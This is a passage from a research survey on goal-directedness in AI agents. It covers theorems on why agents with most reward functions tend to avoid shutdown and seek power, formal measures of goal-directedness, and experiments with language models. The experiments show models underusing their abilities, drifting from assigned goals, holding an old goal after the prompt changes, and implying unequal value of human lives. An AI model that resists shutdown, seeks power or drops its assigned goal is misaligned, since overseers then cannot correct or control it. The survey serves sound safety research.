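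The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states, agents that see the current state, and rewards that depend only on the state. They also require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller set. This symmetry means that swapping rewards between the smaller set and its copy turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Under these conditions, most reward functions lead an agent that maximises its long-run average reward towards larger sets of final states or cycles of states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it.

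In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while moving away from it leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the normal score.

Turner and colleagues caution that an agent that tends not to stay in a certain state may still pass through it on the way to another. In some environments, moving to the state with the most POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They also have no general result about when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

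### Retargetability in place of optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure may be an entire training process, whose output is the trained agent's behaviour. A procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if any setting that leads to A can be rearranged into one that leads to B. Flint used the word differently, for a system that could be given a new target by a microscopic change.

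Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. A setting assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. If death has utility 10, swapping its utility with the cherry's leads him to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's leads him to the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival. Of the six possible settings, two lead to death and four to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting that leads to A has n partners that lead to B, with no partner counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

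The procedure does not have to maximise anything. In one example, it has a numerical setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only at 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. Their main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects keys and swords from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, could not learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not make it produce an agent that did. A method that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room. If it produced an agent that stayed in the first room because a key earned more than a sword, swapping the two rewards would make it produce one that left. By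 the same reasoning, an AI system too weak to resist shutdown shows no tendency to do so, whatever its reward, but a more capable one might.

The result also depends on whether the settings attach rewards to final outcomes or to actions. At the start of the game, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every move except down leads to death. If rewards attach to final outcomes, most settings favour going down, because most outcomes require survival, but if they attach to the first move itself, most settings favour one of the four moves that lead to death. So the claim that agents with most goals try to survive is true only for goals about outcomes. A record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to tell which kind of goal it has, since a utility function over actions can also fit the record.

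### Are goals anything like random draws?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not choose rewards at random, but reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained agent's goals may also differ from the rewards used in training, as Turner argued in his essay on reward. Retargetability partly avoids that problem, because it requires only that different rewards produce agents that behave differently. But an observer learns little about an agent by counting all settings equally if its developers chose one setting for a reason.

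In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks how much follows from that. If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

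Gallow then calculates which actions Sia is more likely to choose than if she picked among her options uniformly at random. He finds that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. More choices can come with more resources, but an agent might also keep more choices open by turning down a large computing budget that ties it to a single project. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the lean towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

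Gallow also separates the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it, which are often confused. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. In the example with four end states, the agent gives up nothing extra by going right, so the example doesn't show this difference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Showing that AI agents would disempower humanity requires showing that they care little enough about the consequences to do it for the sake of power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which may seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care somewhat about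 people elsewhere.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a narrower claim. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the observer knows almost nothing about the agent's goals, so the observer considers every rearrangement of utilities between outcomes equally likely and rules out no utility function. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over the possible outcomes.

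If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually gives an agent a wider range than destruction, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney accepts that real options are rarely nested this way, since most choices open some possibilities and close others.

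He also proves that no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict which of two the agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers the veto, while one that likes only a single outcome prefers the boost:

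| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who does not know which kind of agent is more common can't say which option an unknown agent will probably take.

The prediction is stronger when an agent could gain almost complete control, because it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney thinks the chance of such control would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they already expected a very good result or the attempt had very large downsides. He expects the theorems to be much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors. He points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should cause concern. But he offers no argument that real AI agents' goals are anything like random draws, and allows that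 training could reliably produce agents with no inclination to seek power.

### What behaviour can supply

Behavioural tests can show, at least in simple environments, that an agent performs well on many goals of sufficient depth, which is the main premise Richens and colleagues need. The grid agent's near-perfect record on small grids is not enough, because all its moves served one kind of goal. Experimenters would also have to give it long either-or goals like the one with the door. If it chose well, they could conclude that its policy contained accurate information about the grid, whether or not it planned routes internally.

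Experimenters can also use an agent's behaviour to check some of the assumptions of the power-seeking theorems. They can measure how close the agent comes to the best policy, and they can test retargetability by changing the rewards and retraining it. If they already know the agent's goal, they can work out directly whether avoiding shutdown would serve it, without a theorem about most goals.

Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can't tell from its good performance how likely each possible goal is. Several goals may fit everything the agent has done but lead to different actions when someone tries to switch it off. When an agent exceeds its instructions, this can show that it sought more access than its task required, but not that its goal was a typical draw from all possible goals. Supporting that premise requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

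## Measures of goal-directedness in formal models

Theorems about near-optimal agents do not apply to an agent that pursues a goal badly. In dense mazes, a third of the grid agent's moves were wrong, yet it still seemed to be heading for its goal square. Several researchers have therefore looked for a graded measure of goal-directedness, on which such an agent would score higher than one that moves at random and lower than one that never makes a mistake.

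### Predicting a mouse from its goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base such a measure on Dennett's intentional stance and call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it or away from it. Computing the mouse's score takes four steps:

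1. *Draw a causal graph.* Each variable has an arrow to whatever it directly affects. The side of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. *Pick a decision and a utility.* The decision is the mouse's move. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. *Build a model policy for each level of success.* For every average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
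4. *Compare predictions.* Find the model policy that best predicts the mouse's moves, and measure how much better it does than a guess that treats all moves as equally likely.

The third step assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how often it succeeds. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the left and 60% of the time on the right. The most random way to do equally well is to succeed 80% of the time on both sides, and the goal alone gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

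The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over all the model policies π′ for U. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is what the agent observes before a decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options it has, and E_π is the average over what happens when it follows π. The logarithms are natural ones.

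Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing gives every move a probability of one half, and log(1/2) is −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A model policy that moved towards the cheese 90% of the time would score only 0.15, because it would give too little probability to the mouse's wrong turns. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model policy predicts every move with certainty, so the score is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69.

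A mouse that always turns left is just as regular, but it gets the cheese only half the time. No model policy for cheese predicts its turns better than guessing, so the measure gives it a score of 0 for cheese even though its behaviour is predictable.

In the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues compared their agent with the optimal policy. They counted correct moves and computed the divergence between the agent's move probabilities and those of the optimal policy. This divergence grew with the size of the grid and the density of the walls. MacDermott and colleagues instead compare an agent with a model of roughly the same skill. Their score still falls as skill falls, so a low score could mean that the agent is only weakly directed at the goal or that it lacks the skill to achieve it.

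### Three proved properties

Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. Simpler methods fail this requirement. With a standard formula for noisy choice, for example, doubling all the utilities would make the model more decisive, so a mouse that always took the cheese would look more goal-directed even though its behaviour had not changed.

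The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log |dom(D)| over all the decisions. An agent that picks uniformly at random scores 0, and an agent that follows the only optimal policy scores the maximum. Because the maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A long task gives an agent more opportunity to supply such evidence, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

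A system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. For example, a mouse that reliably turns left at sunrise scores 0 for a utility function that depends only on whether the sun rises.

The first property means that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for *getting* it, because multiplying the utility by −1 turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese". In a single decision, the model policies choose option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where β measures how strongly the agent favours high utility. The 80% mouse has a β of log 2. The model policies also include those with a negative β, which favour low utility. MacDermott and colleagues defend the score as a measure of how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also offer a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse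 than random. Reversing the signs of both the utility and β would still leave the predictions unchanged, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planners, so preferring the explanation in which the agent is trying to succeed is a convention.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often has no particular utility function to test. For these cases, MacDermott and colleagues have the observer choose some target variables, score every utility function over them, and keep the highest score. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: getting the cheese is better, getting it is worse, or it makes no difference.

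The score depends heavily on the choice of targets. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as a utility function over twitches fitted the twitching robot perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Targets can also be too narrow. The goals of an agent that follows instructions change with the instruction, so the targets must include the instruction for the measure to detect the agent's goal-directedness.

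They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. This is because an observer can rewrite any goal about next week as a goal about tomorrow, by giving each of tomorrow's states the average utility of what follows from it. Evidence of a distant goal therefore shows up early, which is useful, but an observer cannot tell from the score whether the agent wants something for its own sake or only as a means.

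### A cliff and a breeze

The experiments were small and used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes the agent up one extra square with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, the agent acted at random on a fixed share of its moves. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the goal-directedness score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. The score for the best-fitting utility function over squares, found by a neural network, fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

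The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, given that an agent that never moved at random scored 37.8. One likely reason is that the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the agent that scored 2.4 was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the measure, like methods for inferring rewards, depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes.

A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy each time:

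| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score from the network's search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward did. In the first row, the search scored lower than the true reward, though it could in principle have matched it. The search can miss the best utility function, so its score is only a lower bound.

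Computing the score requires running other policies in the agent's environment, which is easy in a grid but may be impractical elsewhere. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores if that move leads them to different regions.

### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Predicting what a system does in one set of conditions cannot show whether it meets this definition. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any rock could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

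Their mouse stands on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and aiming left with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three quarters of the time, these numbers would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change should aim left. An experimenter can therefore alter the ice, give the mouse enough trials to notice, and see whether its choices change.

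A further intervention separates ends from means. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Many familiar systems fail this test, including Levine's thermostat, which someone rewired to an air conditioner. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most reinforcement-learning agents, whose policies no longer change after training. Language-model agents are harder to classify because their weights are also fixed, but an agent that reads in its prompt that "left" now moves the marker right may adjust at once.

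Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and utilities in a causal graph under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent chooses optimally after every intervention. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no result, and that this result depends on which variables the analyst labels as *mechanisms*, the rules by which other variables behave. The same mouse can count as an agent under one labelling and not under another. But they concede that their own measure may not hold outside the conditions in which it was computed.

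The rock example shows how the two approaches could be combined. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe. An analyst who treats the rock's size as its decision gets the maximum score of log 10, about 2.30. If the pipe's width varies evenly over ten values while the rock stays the same, the rock blocks the pipe no more often than a rock of random size would, and the score drops to 0. MacDermott and colleagues leave applying their measure under interventions to future work.

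### Comparison with random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to name a goal. They imagine two ways of generating a policy. One draws every action at random. The other draws a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio between its probabilities under the two methods:

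G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

Researchers cannot compute these probabilities directly in a large environment, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies generated from random rewards and from random actions. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward, G is p / (1 − p). When p is 0.8, G is 4, meaning the policy is four times as likely to have come from a random reward as from random actions. A variant gives reward to only a few states or moves, on the grounds that such rewards are simpler and favour agents that plan further ahead.

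One experiment used 10,000 small generated environments with ten states each. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies did so less often than random ones and visited states with more exits, much as the power-seeking theorems predict.

Results from a larger environment, a simulated taxi, were less clear. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and randomly changed half of the actions that kept the taxi where it was. The classifiers rated these altered policies as more typical of random rewards than the originals, which surprised the researchers, who call the tests inconclusive. A classifier could produce the same result if it had learned to detect movement, which tends to accompany optimisation, rather than optimisation itself.

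They also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token in a text, and others from one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier could tell the versions apart by their internal activations, even on a second set of problems. But a model that learns from one token per text is still learning to predict text, and it is unclear why this should make it more goal-directed.

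### Five objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such method measures something objective. They criticise attempts to find goals in a network's internals, partly based on a test with 1,000 small networks. Most of their examples, however, concern behaviour and adapt the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues.

If the grid contains no cheese, all strategies are equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. The formal results already answer this objection, because when every policy earns the same utility, the only model policy is the uniformly random one, and every behaviour scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.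 That is true, but 0 is also the lowest score on the scale. Even a mouse desperately searching for cheese would score 0, so the score means that its behaviour provides no evidence of a desire for cheese, which it may still have.

A stone that cannot move does as well at reaching cheese as any stone could, but because it has only one option, its maximum goal-directedness score is log 1, or 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing results may cover this case.

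If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it turns. The score is again 0, even though the mouse's choice affects its path, because the proof of the property about utilities beyond an agent's influence covers any case in which all policies earn the same utility. An analyst could get a different score by making the utility depend on the path, but that would be a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's performance with what its abilities allow, might also handle the stone and the black hole.

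No theorem about the measure settles how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the mouse has only met cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" are the same utility function and get the same score. Offering it a choice between cheddar and brie would distinguish the two goals, but an observer can always add another condition that no experiment has yet varied. CliffWorld has the same problem, since the narrower goal outscored the true one. The score also depends on how the options are described. A mouse that always picks the right direction scores log 2, or 0.69, if its options are described as two directions, and log 8, or 2.08, if they are described as eight.

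Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, and each takes the other's choice into account. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Because each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal graph contains a loop, which the method of MacDermott and colleagues does not allow. Game theory can handle such loops by looking for strategies that are best replies to each other, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

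An analyst could score one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment, but the score would be valid only until the other mouse changed its policy. Kenton and colleagues' procedure allows several agents and some kinds of loop, but if the mice share the cheese and so have the same utility, it wrongly identifies the pair as a single agent. These limitations matter for AI systems in which many agents work together.

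### Whether the score belongs to the system

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that calling something an agent requires first choosing where the system ends, which variables can count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes count as adaptation.

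The developers of the measures largely agree that the results depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if the analyst leaves a utility variable out of the graph, its causes take its place. In their example of a mouse crossing ice to get cheese, leaving out the cheese would make the mouse appear to want to reach a position. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

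The mouse's score depends on the choice of graph, decision and utility, just as a train's speed depends on the frame of reference. It is not arbitrary, because once all three are fixed, anyone who computes it gets 0.19, and only a change in the mouse's behaviour can alter it. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is in general. But a score for a stated goal in a stated environment is still a fact about the system, and researchers can use it to compare two agents or to follow one agent through training.

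The dependence on a frame is a bigger problem when an observer doesn't know which variables matter, because an agent pursuing something the frame omits may get a misleadingly low score. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents present, and to look for features such as persistence without attributing goals. Simulations could reveal behaviour that a small causal graph leaves out, but observers would still have to decide which outcome an agent was persisting towards and how large a change of course should count as giving up.

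## Behavioural experiments on language-model agents

An agent that scores low on a formal measure of goal-directedness may lack the skill to reach its goal, or may have the skill but not use it. Experiments on language models have tried to tell these cases apart. They have also tested whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, whether it keeps an assigned goal under pressure, and whether its mistakes are biased in one direction.

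### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They gave language models control of simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. The model was not told the heights, but it could measure each block any number of times. Each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height.

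Suppose one block is 8.5 centimetres high and another is 8. A model that measures each block once will get their order wrong about a third of the time. If it averages sixteen measurements of each, it will get the order wrong about 4% of the time. A model that stops after one measurement of each will therefore often build a lower tower than it could have.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it believes to be highest. Goal-directedness is

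GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result),

where each result is an average over many runs.

Given three blocks, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 but only averages 15.6. Its GD is 0.6 because it isn't using all of its ability. A second model that also averages 15.6, but measures too badly to do any better, has a GD of 1.

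In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the updates it received included an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. For each task, the researchers tested the parts separately, such as thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and building a given arrangement.

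"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, run in March and April 2025, on tasks that involved measuring and arranging blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without taking any more. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

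The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The method can distinguish inability from lack of effort only if the model knows how to combine the parts of the task. Everitt and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models nearly always did, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that balances accuracy against brevity would have a goal-directedness score below 1 even if it balanced the two perfectly. A low score is therefore evidence that the model doesn't put all its ability into the goal in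 the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model optimises nothing. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

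They fitted the answers with a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

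The fit could have failed, because the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers to account for the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes. It can't simply store the answers, as the twitching robot's utility function stored the twitches. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted comparisons it had not been fitted to, and did so more accurately for larger language models. Larger language models also had fewer circular preferences like those of the fruit trader. For the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every answer were a coin toss.

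Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In 20 short scenarios, they valued a starting situation roughly according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when unrealistic probabilities replaced the realistic ones.

An agent may rank options consistently without acting on that ranking. The researchers therefore asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the ranking carries over to another kind of question, but the models only said what they would choose, and an agent with tools might act differently.

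The order of the options also complicates the results, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when it is option A and 50% of the time when it is option B. The pooled figure is 70%, and the fitted model attributes all the variation to randomness in the utilities, although some of it is a predictable response to position. A model that always answered "A" would choose every outcome half the time, so it would appear indifferent between all 500. Larger models gave more consistent answers when the researchers varied how they presented a comparison, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

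Pooling also cannot show whether rewording the question would change the ranking. The required format forces a model to choose even when it has no settled preference, but Thornley argued in his discussion of coherence theorems that an agent can lack a preference between options without being exploitable.

The most striking results are "exchange rates". From GPT-4o's answers, the researchers inferred that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such figures, they fitted the utility of N lives with a curve of the form

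U(N) = a ln N + b,

with different values of a and b for each country. If two countries have an a of 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about ten to one, because ln 10 is 2.3. Since the rate grows exponentially with the gap between the curves, a moderate error in the fit would change it a great deal. The researchers add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more if someone asks it directly. Neither answer has an obvious claim to be the model's real preference.

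GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later show another limit on its consistency. They followed a hyperbolic curve, which values a sum n months away at 1/(1 + kn) of its full amount. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in ten months is worth $750 now, so the agent would rather have $1,000 at once. If both payments are delayed by another 30 months, the $1,000 is worth $250 and the $1,500 is worth $300, so the agent would rather wait for the larger sum. The agent's choices at each time fit a utility function, but after planning to wait for the $1,500, it would switch to the $1,000 once the 30 months had passed.

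### Goals under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep a goal over time. Each agent managed a fictional firm's investments and was prompted either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. No available stock was good for both goals. During the simulation, the agent received emails from unhappy investors and news about successful competitors, which all favoured the other goal but never told the agent to switch.

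To measure drift, the researchers ran each agent with and without this pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. An agent that chose stocks equally badly in both runs would score 0, so a lack of skill alone does not count as drift.

The four agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only described the goal of maximising profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Agents told to minimise emissions drifted too, so a hidden preference for the environment, or for profit, can't explain all the drift. Arike and colleagues found that as the agents drifted, they also became more likely to repeat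 patterns from earlier in the text.

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps, all of these kept to the goal of maximising profit, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

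The team then ran GPT-4o mini for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and had a newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. The goal and the pressure had not changed, so the record of earlier actions must have made the difference.

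In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited its original prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This result alone could mean either that the models held to their first goal or that they copied their earlier actions. Copying explains more of Qwen3-235B's behaviour, because that model also continued GPT-4o mini's drift towards a goal that the prompt had never set. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal.

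Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. In the takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini did not fully return to profitable stocks until the prompt stated that "the entire budget" included stocks the agent already held, after which it did so consistently. Someone who saw only the results from the earlier prompt might have concluded that GPT-5-mini had a weaker goal, when it had only interpreted the task differently.

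Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that prioritise the developer's prompt over a user's message are less likely to drift. They gave each model a user message that contradicted its assigned goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the assigned goal every time, consistent with their resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it readily continued another agent's drift. A single test of obedience therefore does not reliably predict whether an agent will keep its goal during a long task.

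The stock-market experiments used only ten runs per condition. The team also tried a simulated emergency room, where agents had to prioritise insured patients despite pressure to put the sickest first. They found that the effect of another agent's history depended heavily on the setting.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, Hägele and colleagues measure how far a model's failures have a common direction, as they should if it steadily pursues the wrong goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

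error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. One way to measure the error is to write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and to add up the squared differences from the correct list. A model that always chooses B has an error of 2, all of it bias. If it chooses A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

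bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48.

The variance is 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 0.72. The error is 1.2, and 0.72/1.2 gives an incoherence of 0.6.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

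The word "incoherence" can mislead, as the last row shows. All the errors in that row are the same mistake, yet the incoherence is 0.9 because the model usually avoids that mistake. The measure depends on how often a model repeats an error from one attempt to the next, and a model that is nearly always right cannot repeat an error often.

The main results use a related formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but the researchers found similar patterns with the squared differences used here.

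### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually at least 30 times on each task. The tasks included repairing real software and answering questions about general knowledge, AI safety and difficult science.

On all of these, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones made fewer errors.

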